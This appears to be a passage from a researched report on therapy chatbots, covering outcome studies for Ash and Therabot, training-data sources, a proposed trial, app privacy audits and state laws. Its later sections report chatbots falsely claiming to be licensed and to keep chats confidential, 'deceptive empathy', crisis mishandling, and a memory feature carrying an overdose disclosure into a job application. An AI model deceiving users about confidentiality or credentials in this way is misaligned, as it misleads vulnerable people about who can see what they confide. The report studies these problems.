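The study had no control group. People often look for help when they feel especially bad, and many would have improved anyway. About a quarter were also seeing a therapist, and more than a third were taking psychiatric medication. The researchers reviewed 1,808 user records but could include only people who answered at least one follow-up questionnaire, so the results leave out anyone who gave up on Ash quickly. Even among the 305 people included, almost half (147) showed little change.

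Hull and colleagues acknowledge that the design can't rule out placebo effects or natural recovery, but argue that the improvement was larger than would be expected from either, based on other studies. They also compare Ash's effect sizes of 0.93 for depression and 0.79 for anxiety with averages of 0.61 and 0.54 for psychotherapy. This comparison is misleading because Ash's figures measure how much one group changed over time, while reviews of psychotherapy usually measure how much more treated patients improved than untreated ones.

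The study's lead author works for Slingshot. The Hemingway Report's *Reflections on Slingshot's Real World Study*, written by a consultant to the company, also says the study can't support causal claims. The study now has a more modest title, *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health: A Real-World Pilot* (Hull, 2025).

To test Ash's safety, the researchers gave it ten messages about problems such as delusions and suicidal thoughts, and generated 100 replies to each. About 88% of the replies were appropriate, and a separate filter caught the rest. Experts quoted by Stat News called the test rudimentary, according to ClearHealthCosts. The messages came from Moore and colleagues, who wrote that they did not intend their experiments as a benchmark, since "therapy is not a multiple choice test".

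Even less evidence is available on Tee. Becker's Behavioral Health describes Tee's price ($19.99 a month after a free week) and its algorithms for passing risky conversations to a clinician, but gives no figures on whether users get better.

Depression scores fell by 51% with Therabot and 30% with Ash. This doesn't show that dialogues written by clinicians are better training data than real sessions, because the two studies had different participants and Therabot's users got daily prompts from a research team. Neither study shows whether its chatbot would have worked better or worse with the other's training data.

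### Five sources of training material

Besides keeping clients' sessions or paying clinicians to write for three years, companies can use sessions that researchers recorded with consent, buy or download published transcripts, or have a language model write synthetic dialogues. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares ten public collections. One of them, AnnoMI, consists of performed demonstrations of motivational interviewing, a method of helping people change their habits.

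| Source | Scale | Permission | Cost | Known weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions kept from routine care | Over 100,000 hours for Ash; 140 million messages held by Talkspace | Ranges from a default setting to each client's consent | Low per session, because the software already records them | Therapists' errors; few sessions rated for quality |
| Sessions recorded for research | Usually hundreds | Each participant's consent, which may not cover a commercial chatbot | High, because staff must recruit, record and often rate | Narrow groups of clients; one or two methods |
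| Published or licensed transcripts | AnnoMI has 133 dialogues; one study used about 1,600 sessions from Alexander Street | The publisher's terms, which may forbid commercial use | From nothing to a licence fee | Performances, or many sessions with few clients |
| Dialogues written by clinicians | Over 100,000 hours of work for Therabot | Only the writers' | Very high | Likely to be tidier than real therapy |
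| Synthetic dialogues | 1,000 to 2,800 in each of four public collections, with no fixed limit | None from clients, unless the dialogues start from their words | Very low | Overly cooperative clients; therapists' replies have too little effect |

Slingshot and Dartmouth both report 100,000 hours, but Slingshot counts hours of conversation and Dartmouth counts hours of work. Writing and checking a ten-minute exchange could easily take an hour, so Ash has probably learned from far more text than Dartmouth's chatbot. At $40 an hour, Dartmouth's work would cost about $4 million. That would be expensive for a university, but Slingshot has raised $93 million and could afford to do the same.

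Recordings made for research are scarcer but often better documented. *Scaling Therapy Supervision* used 318 sessions from one trial and 102 from another, all with people who had schizophrenia or related illnesses. Experts rated 30 of them. Rating a session often takes longer than the session did, which helps explain why nobody has rated an archive of 100,000 hours. Training a model only on these recordings would prepare it well to help people with psychosis socialise, but very little to respond to the nurse's grief.

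The Alexander Street sessions in the table are the ones Chen and colleagues studied, and they come from 37 clients. Even if the sessions are good, a model trained on them might learn the habits of those clients and their therapists instead of therapy in general.

### Where synthetic dialogues fall short

Synthetic dialogues are the obvious alternative for a company that needs training data quickly, provided that the model writing them wasn't trained on private sessions. They look convincing at first because the client arrives distressed, the therapist responds sensibly, and the client leaves hopeful.

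Gong and colleagues compared how clients' emotions change during real and synthetic counselling conversations. They had a language model label the emotion in each remark, then calculated how much the counsellor's reply helped to predict the client's next emotional state once they knew her current one. To remove coincidences, they shuffled the counsellor's replies among similar moments and subtracted the result. The replies improved the prediction more in real conversations. In synthetic ones, clients tended to follow a predictable path towards feeling better, whatever the counsellor had just said, partly because one model often wrote both sides.

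A chatbot trained on such dialogues might learn that people feel better after about 20 exchanges without learning what helps them. When Gong and colleagues changed the instructions for generating dialogues, the timing of recovery became more realistic, but the clients still responded too little to what the counsellor said.

The study compared synthetic dialogues with 1,300 online chats between people in distress and trained peer supporters. These chats weren't therapy sessions and were much shorter, so the study can't show how much synthetic dialogues differ from a year of treatment. That difference could well be larger than the one it measured.

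*CounselTraj* (2026) also finds that synthetic clients cooperate too readily, rarely give short answers and tell the counsellor a great deal at the start. A synthetic version of the nurse would mention her brother, the fire and her guilt in her first few sentences. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Words Caught in the Heart*, think this happens because developers give the model a clinician's summary of the case, so the simulated client understands herself as well as her therapist does.

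Xiao and colleagues' own system plans how a client would express herself, using speech habits taken from earlier dialogues. Two counsellors and two researchers thought its remarks sounded like AI 7% of the time, compared with 43–67% for other systems. This could be a way to learn from a small number of consenting clients. But 97 of the 115 cases they used came from PsyDial, a Chinese collection in which a language model had already rewritten the clients' side to protect their privacy. The system was therefore mostly matching speech habits that were partly produced by a language model.

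### Learning from preferences instead of sessions

Developers can also use preference training, in which people or software rank possible replies and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Session transcripts don't include such rankings, because they record only what the therapist said and not the alternatives.

*Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 335 people who had experienced mental health problems about what they wanted from a therapist. Nearly two-thirds put empathy first. The researchers then trained models to follow these preferences and compared how they answered 600 questions. A model trained only for empathy won 94% of its comparisons on empathy but 48% on safety. A model trained for both won 78% on empathy and 63% on safety. Ordinary fine-tuning on empathetic replies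 produced a model that won only 21% on empathy, which suggests that the training method can matter as much as the source of the examples.

The main judges were simulations of 50 survey respondents, produced by a language model. Clinicians also preferred the new model to the original, but they agreed with one another about overall quality barely more than chance would predict. The test also covered only single replies, so it can't show whether preference training teaches a chatbot to notice after two weeks that it guessed wrong.

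Real sessions may be more necessary for testing chatbots than for training them. In *Scaling Therapy Supervision*, language models checked recorded sessions against 60 criteria for good cognitive behavioural therapy. The best model reached a balanced accuracy of 0.72, where guessing would score 0.5. A better grader could score both chatbots and therapists, and some developers already use similar scores as a reward during training.

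But a chatbot can follow a therapy manual closely without helping anyone. Gong and colleagues note that synthetic dialogues can equal or beat real ones on the usual quality ratings, even though they lack the responsiveness of real conversation. Developers who rely on those ratings could easily miss this difference. They need real sessions for comparison to catch it, but perhaps only dozens or hundreds, which volunteers could provide.

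### Comparisons that come close

No published experiment appears to isolate what private clinical data adds. Several use roughly the right design, fine-tuning the same small model, Llama 3 8B, on different datasets and comparing the results. *Roleplaying with Structure* (2025) compares synthetic datasets with Psych8k, a set of real interactions that GPT-4 rewrote. It treats Psych8k as the real-world standard, while *MAGneT* (2025) lists it as synthetic. The rewriting may have removed the hesitations and misunderstandings that would make real sessions valuable.

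The collections also differ in size and format. *Graph2Counsel* (2026) fine-tuned one model on 28,434 examples, another on 14,597 and a third on 8,840. The first model saw only the client's latest remark in each example, while the others saw the whole conversation so far. If one model did better, the source of the dialogues might not be the reason.

Some experiments involve no real clients. In *The Thinking Therapist* (2025), a language model wrote 100 therapy sessions, and the researcher used the best 50 to train a smaller model, then tested it with simulated patients. This is an inexpensive way to compare training methods. But if the simulated patients are as cooperative as other synthetic clients, a chatbot could do well with them and still struggle with a person who says "not really" and changes the subject.

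Human trials comparing specialised chatbots with ChatGPT have had conflicting results. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effectiveness of a Psychological Counseling Domain-Specific Chatbot (Nancy)*, randomly assigned 501 adults to use a counselling chatbot called Nancy, use ChatGPT, read a mental health e-book or join a waiting list. After 28 days, Nancy's users scored 2.1 points lower on the PHQ-9 depression scale than ChatGPT's, a moderate advantage. However, the figures also imply that people who read the e-book ended up nearly three points more depressed than those on the waiting list. The e-book is unlikely to be that harmful, so chance or differences in who dropped out may have affected the results.

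*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT and a chatbot based on solution-focused therapy both reduced depression compared with no treatment. The difference between the two chatbots wasn't significant, but a study of 185 people in three groups could have missed a modest one. Even if a specialised chatbot did clearly better, its training data might not be the reason, because such products also differ from ChatGPT in their instructions and design.

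### An experiment that would settle it

Slingshot could run the simplest test itself by training a second Ash with the same original model, clinicians' annotations and safety filters, but without the 100,000 hours of transcripts, and randomly assigning new users to one of the two chatbots. Talkspace could do the same with Tee.

An independent team would learn more by starting with four copies of one strong open model. The first copy would get only well-written instructions. The team would fine-tune the second on dialogues written by clinicians, the third on synthetic dialogues, and the fourth on real sessions whose clients had specifically agreed to this use, with the same amount of text for each. All four would then get the same preference training, safety filters and app. Since real sessions are cheaper than clinicians' writing, the team should repeat the comparison with equal budgets instead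 of equal amounts of text.

Clinicians would first rate how each of the four versions continued moments from real sessions, without knowing which version they were rating. The team would have kept these moments out of the training data, and would particularly use ones where a client had just rejected the therapist's guess. The ratings would directly test the skills that real sessions are supposed to teach. Any version that passed basic safety checks would then enter a randomised trial lasting at least six months, since a four-week trial can't show whether a chatbot handles a long course of support well.

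The trial would have to be large. The team wants to show that a chatbot trained without real sessions is at most *m* points worse on the PHQ-9 than one trained with them. If scores have a standard deviation of *s*, and the two chatbots are in fact equally good, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ m².

The 1.96 limits the chance of passing a chatbot that is *m* points worse to 2.5%, and the 0.84 gives an equally good chatbot an 80% chance of passing. The standard deviation among Ash's users at six weeks was about 6 points. If the largest acceptable shortfall is one point, which is about half of Nancy's advantage over ChatGPT, each group needs about 565 people. With four groups and a quarter of participants dropping out, the team would have to recruit about 3,000 people, six times as many as Zhu and colleagues did.

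If the version trained on real sessions performed better, the team should train further copies on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 sessions to find out how many are needed. If the benefit levelled off after a few thousand, volunteers could supply them all, and a company would have no technical reason to keep everyone else's sessions by default.

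## What the source of its training data means for a companion's trustworthiness

Even if the experiment showed that training on real sessions makes a better chatbot, people deciding whether to confide in it would need to know more than how well it performs. The nurse's brother, Danny, might be one of them. He is recovering from his overdose, can't get a therapist for months, and downloads a companion system whose maker trained it on retained therapy sessions, including his sister's.

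Danny might ask whether the companion behaves well, whether its maker built it fairly, and whether he can trust the maker with what he types. The answers can differ. Therabot's developers used no client's private sessions, yet staff had to correct 13 of its replies during the trial. Slingshot trained Ash on transcripts of real care and reports that users improved, but it doesn't explain what the people in the transcripts agreed to. A company could build a safe chatbot from volunteers' sessions and then misuse Danny's conversations.

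### Does a wrongful origin make a companion misaligned?

AI researchers call a system aligned when it reliably acts as its users or developers intend or, more broadly, in keeping with human values. Someone who thinks the maker wronged the nurse might argue that a companion must respect confidences to count as aligned, because it exists to receive them. On this view, the companion is misaligned even if it replies kindly, because its maker created it by breaching confidences.

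The conclusion doesn't follow, because the maker committed the breach, while alignment describes how the companion acts. Suppose two companies end up with identical parameters, one by training on volunteers' sessions and the other by training on sessions it had no right to use. Their chatbots would respond to Danny in the same way, so neither could be better aligned. Many surgeons in early 19th-century Britain learned anatomy from stolen bodies, and the theft didn't make them worse at operating.

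A chatbot can behave badly even if nobody has trained it on private sessions. *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, by Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, describes an 18-month study of seven peer counsellors who wrote instructions for general-purpose models to conduct cognitive behavioural therapy. Three psychologists also judged 27 simulated sessions, based on conversations that the clients and counsellors had agreed to make public. The team identified 15 kinds of ethical violation, such as reinforcing users' negative beliefs and mishandling crises. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3, and newer ones may do better.

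The source of the data can still affect a companion's behaviour. A companion that memorised part of the nurse's session might repeat the story of the bakery fire to Danny, who would recognise it. That would be a fault in the companion as well as in its maker. But this kind of leak could happen just as easily if his sister had consented, and the company can test for it.

It is clearer to say that the maker did wrong, and to test the companion separately, than to call the companion misaligned. The argument does succeed if a system counts as aligned only when its maker has treated everyone fairly, including the nurse. But then Danny could know that the companion is misaligned without knowing whether it will respond safely when he says he wants to use drugs again.

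### The maker's record as evidence

The breach matters more to whether Danny should trust the company. How it treated past clients is evidence of how it will treat present users, because the same people often make both decisions for similar commercial reasons. Tim Rubin, a founder of Wellness AI, told a reporter for KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist* that an investor had advised him not to swear off advertising, since the data was "the most valuable thing about having an app like this".

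How much Danny should change his mind depends on how strongly the two kinds of conduct are correlated. Suppose he first puts the chance at 50% that the company will use his conversations in ways he wouldn't expect, and that companies that do this are three times as likely as others to have trained on clients' sessions without asking. Learning that the company trained on sessions without asking should raise his estimate to 75%. If such companies are only one and a half times as likely to have done so, his estimate should rise to 60%. These ratios are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real one.

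The company's reasons are also evidence of how it will treat Danny's conversations. If it used the nurse's sessions because it thinks removing identifiers is enough, the same reasoning allows it to use his conversations. If it thinks patients owe their records to future patients, then by that reasoning Danny owes his too, because he benefits from the records of earlier patients. If the company asked the nurse and accepted her refusal, Danny has some reason to expect the same treatment.

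This evidence is weaker if the company has changed owners since. A clean record may also be weak evidence, since a start-up might write its own dialogues only because it has no sessions to use. So Danny has a reason to be wary of a maker that breached confidences, but he can't infer from the breach that its chatbot will give him bad advice.

### A therapist's voice without a therapist's duties

A companion's way of talking can mislead Danny about what its maker owes him. Iftikhar and colleagues use the term "deceptive empathy" for replies such as "I hear you" and "I understand", which create a false sense of emotional connection. A therapist who says these things has a duty of confidentiality and could lose her licence for breaking it, but a chatbot can produce the same words when nobody has that duty.

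Training on real sessions might make this worse. Therapists often begin treatment by promising to keep what the client says confidential. A model trained on enough first sessions could learn to make the same promise, which may no longer be true when a companion makes it. This is speculation, but it would be another way for the source of the data to affect behaviour, whether or not the clients had consented.

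Chatbots playing a therapist have already promised confidentiality. In the Consumer Federation of America's *Mental Health Chatbot Complaint June 10* (2025), consumer and privacy groups asked for an investigation of Character.AI and Meta AI Studio, which let users create their own chatbot characters. The groups alleged that "therapy bots" on both platforms falsely claimed to be licensed and to keep chats confidential, quoting one claim that "of course everything you say to me is confidential". Both companies' terms allowed them to use the chats for purposes such as product development and marketing.

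Texas's attorney general opened an inquiry into Character.AI and Meta in August 2025. According to JURIST's *Texas launches inquiry into deceptive advertising and privacy risks*, Character.AI replied that its characters are fictional and clearly labelled as entertainment, and Meta said it identifies its chatbots as AI. But Danny could read a notice that the therapist is fictional and still not know that the company keeps a record of what he said.

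### What users expect

Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support at least once a month. Some wrongly believed that rules such as HIPAA protected their conversations. Participants often underestimated or misunderstood the risks in how companies handle such data, and they tended to assume that a chatbot with human-like empathy had human-like accountability. The researchers avoided the word "privacy" when recruiting so they wouldn't attract people who were especially worried about it, but 21 interviews can't show how common these beliefs are.

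Larger surveys find more uncertainty than confidence. According to AARP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools*, 57% of older adults are unsure who will have access to health information they enter into an AI tool, and 34% believe that regulations protect their information if the tool calls itself "HIPAA compliant". That belief would usually be wrong for an app Danny downloads himself, because using the label doesn't make a company subject to HIPAA. Pew Research Center's *From diagnoses to treatments* (2026) reports on a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults. Nearly all of those who used chatbots for health information found it at least somewhat helpful, but they were split on whether they felt comfortable sharing personal health information.

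*I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025), an analysis of Reddit posts, describes users who knew that therapists' confidentiality rules don't apply to ChatGPT and deliberately avoided revealing too much. The ChatGPT users in Tran and colleagues' experiment also doubted that their chats would stay private. Others confide in chatbots for reasons unrelated to confidentiality. Vince Lahey, a chatbot user in Arizona, told KFF Health News that he shares more with chatbots than with his therapist because "I don't care about their perception of me". A substantial minority of users probably misunderstand the law, but the evidence doesn't show that most expect a therapist's confidentiality.

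### What 25 mental health apps do with data

*What's On Your Mind?* (Georgiou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the behaviour of 25 popular Android apps for mental health and life coaching with their privacy policies. The researchers scanned each app for 432 known trackers, which are other companies' code that reports on how people use an app. They then used 20 of the apps on a phone and recorded which outside services each one contacted, leaving out five that required access through an employer or health provider. They analysed the policies with language models and checked the results against their own reading.

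In 24 of the 25 apps, the researchers found at least one tracker that the privacy policy didn't name. In 18 of the 20 apps they could use fully, the policy left out at least half of the trackers. The companion app Talkie contained 21 trackers, and its policy named none of them. Happify told new users that their answers "remain completely confidential", but its policy named only two of its 11 trackers.

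Of the 20 apps, 14 contacted at least one advertising or marketing service. Such a service could infer that Danny was looking for help because he kept opening the app, without reading anything he typed. These findings don't show that the apps sent conversations to advertisers. Some trackers only report crashes, and the researchers usually couldn't see what information a tracker received.

Georgiou and colleagues warn against treating the gaps as proof of deliberate misconduct. They notified all 25 developers in November 2026, and three had replied within four days. Hapday's developer updated its policy to name its AI providers and several other services. Limbic's developer said a customer support tool had added a microphone permission that the app never used. Some of the gaps seem to come from carelessness, but Danny's data reaches the same companies whether or not the gaps are deliberate.

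KFF Health News found similar inconsistencies in Apple's app store. Of the roughly 45 AI therapy apps it reviewed, several were listed as not tracking users or sharing data with advertisers, but their privacy policies described doing so. Two developers said the policies were mistaken and promised to correct them.

Users also can't easily find out which AI companies receive their words. Fourteen of the 25 Android apps had policies that mentioned outside AI providers, but only five policies named them. Ash's policy did not mention outside AI processing when the researchers collected it in July 2026. Yet according to Healthcare Brew, Slingshot had added a notice to Ash's sign-up earlier that year. The notice says that users' messages may go to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that neither company will store them or train on them. Slingshot added it, with a box to tick, after Apple began requiring explicit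 permission before apps share data with third-party AI.

### Users' conversations as the next training set

Danny's conversations could help to build the companion's next version, just as his sister's sessions helped to build this one. Georgiou and colleagues found that policies differ widely on this kind of reuse:

| What the privacy policy states | Apps |
|---|---|
| The company trains AI on users' content | Noah, Pi, 7 Cups, Youper |
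| The company does not train on it | Stoic, Wysa |
| The company rules out some training | BetterUp excludes general-purpose models; Replika excludes other companies' models but trains its own safety algorithms on anonymised parts of messages |
| The policy mentions AI but not whether anyone trains on users' content | Rocky, Aura, Yana, Headspace, Rosebud, Clarity, Hapday |

Help Net Security's *Mental health apps are collecting more than emotional conversations* reports that an earlier version of the study also described a policy that let the company license trained models derived from users' information to others. If Danny later asked for deletion, he would have the same problem as his sister with any model already trained on his messages. With 15 of the 25 apps, he would have to request deletion by email, which would create another record that he used a mental health app.

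Many people confide in general-purpose chatbots instead. Psychiatric Times' *Chatbot Privacy Is an Oxymoron* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Google could use conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini to improve their models unless the user opted out. Anthropic had required people to opt in before it trained on their conversations with Claude, but in September 2025 it began asking every user to choose whether to allow this. It keeps the data for five years if they agree and 30 days if they refuse. One participant in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) used Claude for almost anything related to mental health because of Anthropic's data protections. Someone who chooses a chatbot for its company's data policy has to keep checking whether the policy has changed.

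Danny's claim is weaker than his sister's in one respect, because no therapist promised him confidentiality and nobody has settled what people should expect from a companion. But the company chose to make its product talk like a therapist. It can't reasonably use that resemblance to get him to confide in the product, then call the resemblance irrelevant when deciding what to do with what he said.

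### A memory that crosses settings

A companion can carry a disclosure from one part of Danny's life to another even if no model is trained on that disclosure. Many chatbots have a memory feature, which stores information about a user and adds it to later conversations. Danny can usually view and delete this stored information, which he can't do with anything the model memorised in training.

*Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical cancer survivor who has no legal duty to tell insurers about the past diagnosis. The survivor tells a chatbot that they fear the cancer will return, and later asks it to help with an insurance questionnaire. Using what it has stored, the chatbot writes answers that leave out the cancer but mention the survivor's routine hospital check-ups and time off work for health reasons. The insurer's software, which has no access to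 the chatbot, then rates the survivor as a higher risk.

A harm is called "compositional" if each step was lawful, the harm needed every step, and the outcome broke the norms of the setting where the person first disclosed the information. Someone who checked only the chatbot or only the insurer would find nothing wrong. The applicant read the answers and chose to submit them, which is a partial objection, but people ask for help with forms because they don't know how the recipient will interpret what they write.

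The same thing could happen to Danny if he asked his companion to help with a job application. When he asks how to explain six months without work, a memory feature that searches for relevant notes might well retrieve the one about the overdose. KC and colleagues want systems to store the limits of the original setting along with the information, so that they don't use it just because it's relevant. A companion built entirely from dialogues written by clinicians would need the same limits.

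### What the law covers

Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) is one of the few laws that directly regulate what companies do with these conversations. It covers generative AI chatbots that hold conversations "similar to the confidential communications" a person would have with a licensed therapist. It applies only if the supplier claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that the chatbot can provide therapy or help people manage mental health conditions. Danny's companion would probably qualify, even if its maker called it a guide.

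The supplier may not sell Utah users' health information or what they type, or share either with third parties, with a few exceptions. For example, it can share health information with a contractor that helps run the chatbot if both follow HIPAA's privacy and security rules. It can't use what Danny types to choose or tailor advertisements for other products. That rule addresses a worry Gross and van Kolfschooten (2026) raise in *Advertising to the distressed*, that people who confide in chatbots about insomnia may later see advertisements for sleep supplements. The supplier must tell users that the chatbot is AI before they first use it, after seven days away and whenever they ask. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $2,500.

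The ban on selling what users type has no exception for de-identified text, so it is arguably stricter than HIPAA. But the chapter doesn't stop a supplier from training its own models on the conversations, and it doesn't mention selling those models or require suppliers to disclose where their original training data came from. A company could apparently build a companion from therapy sessions, train the next version on Danny's conversations and license that version to others without breaking this law.

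Most newer laws deal with other risks. *State laws on AI therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026) counts six states with laws aimed at AI therapy or mental health chatbots by late October 2026. Four of them, including Illinois and Nevada, restrict who may offer therapy through AI, and Tennessee bars companies from advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional. The count leaves out a Maine law on AI therapy, signed in April and described in JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026).

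Moen also lists 12 laws on companion chatbots in 11 states. These laws mainly require operators to tell users they are talking to AI and to provide referrals to crisis services. Oregon's law, which takes effect in January 2027, lets people sue for $1,000 per violation, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). California and New York passed further protections for minors in autumn 2026. In California, operators must either determine every user's age or apply the protections to everyone, as Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*.

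Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) notes that only a small subset of the bills on chatbot data would restrict training, and those concerned minors' data. A draft bill in the U.S. Congress (2026) would require a parent's consent before a company processed a minor's chat logs, and would also restrict the use of chat logs for training.

### Five requirements for makers

The gaps in these laws suggest that a maker should, to begin with, have to publish where its training material came from, roughly how much came from each source, and what the people in it agreed to. Slingshot would then have to show the consent wording behind its 100,000 hours of transcripts. This answers those who think clinical records should serve future patients, because they expect institutions to account for how they use the records. It also gives Danny a record to judge the maker by. A company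 may worry about helping competitors, but it can publish a consent form without releasing the transcripts.

Under the view that each client must agree first, the companion's maker needs separate permission to train on users' conversations. The setting should be off by default, and the companion should work equally well for people who refuse. Danny shouldn't have to decide at three in the morning, when he has opened the app because he wants to use drugs. The maker could ask him a few days later, and again if it wanted to use his conversations for a different product.

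Contextual integrity requires limits on the companion's memory. What Danny says while seeking support should stay in those conversations unless he chooses to use it elsewhere. Before drawing on the overdose for a job application, the companion should ask him, and it should then mark the sentences that depend on the overdose.

Companies that rely on lawful de-identification should have to publish the results of tests for leakage. Their case depends on nobody being able to connect the text to a client, so testers should try to extract sessions using what a relative or colleague would know, as well as what a stranger could find online. Danny knows about the fire, the night shifts and the overdose, so he could probably get more out of the model than a stranger, and would recognise more of it.

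People who want companies to delete transcripts argue, as the Supreme Court did in *Jaffee*, that a patient must know before she speaks whether the law will protect her words. A companion should therefore start by saying something like, "I am not a therapist, and the law does not protect our conversations as it protects therapy. The company keeps them for 30 days, and a court can order it to hand them over." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that the company must produce users' conversations if subpoenaed, and that talking to AI should have the same kind of privacy as talking to a therapist. Until the law provides that privacy, some users will want a companion that stores nothing. Such a companion would be less helpful to Danny, because it couldn't detect that he had stopped mentioning his support group. The maker could let him choose for each conversation, so he could leave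 its memory on most of the time and turn it off before talking about the overdose.
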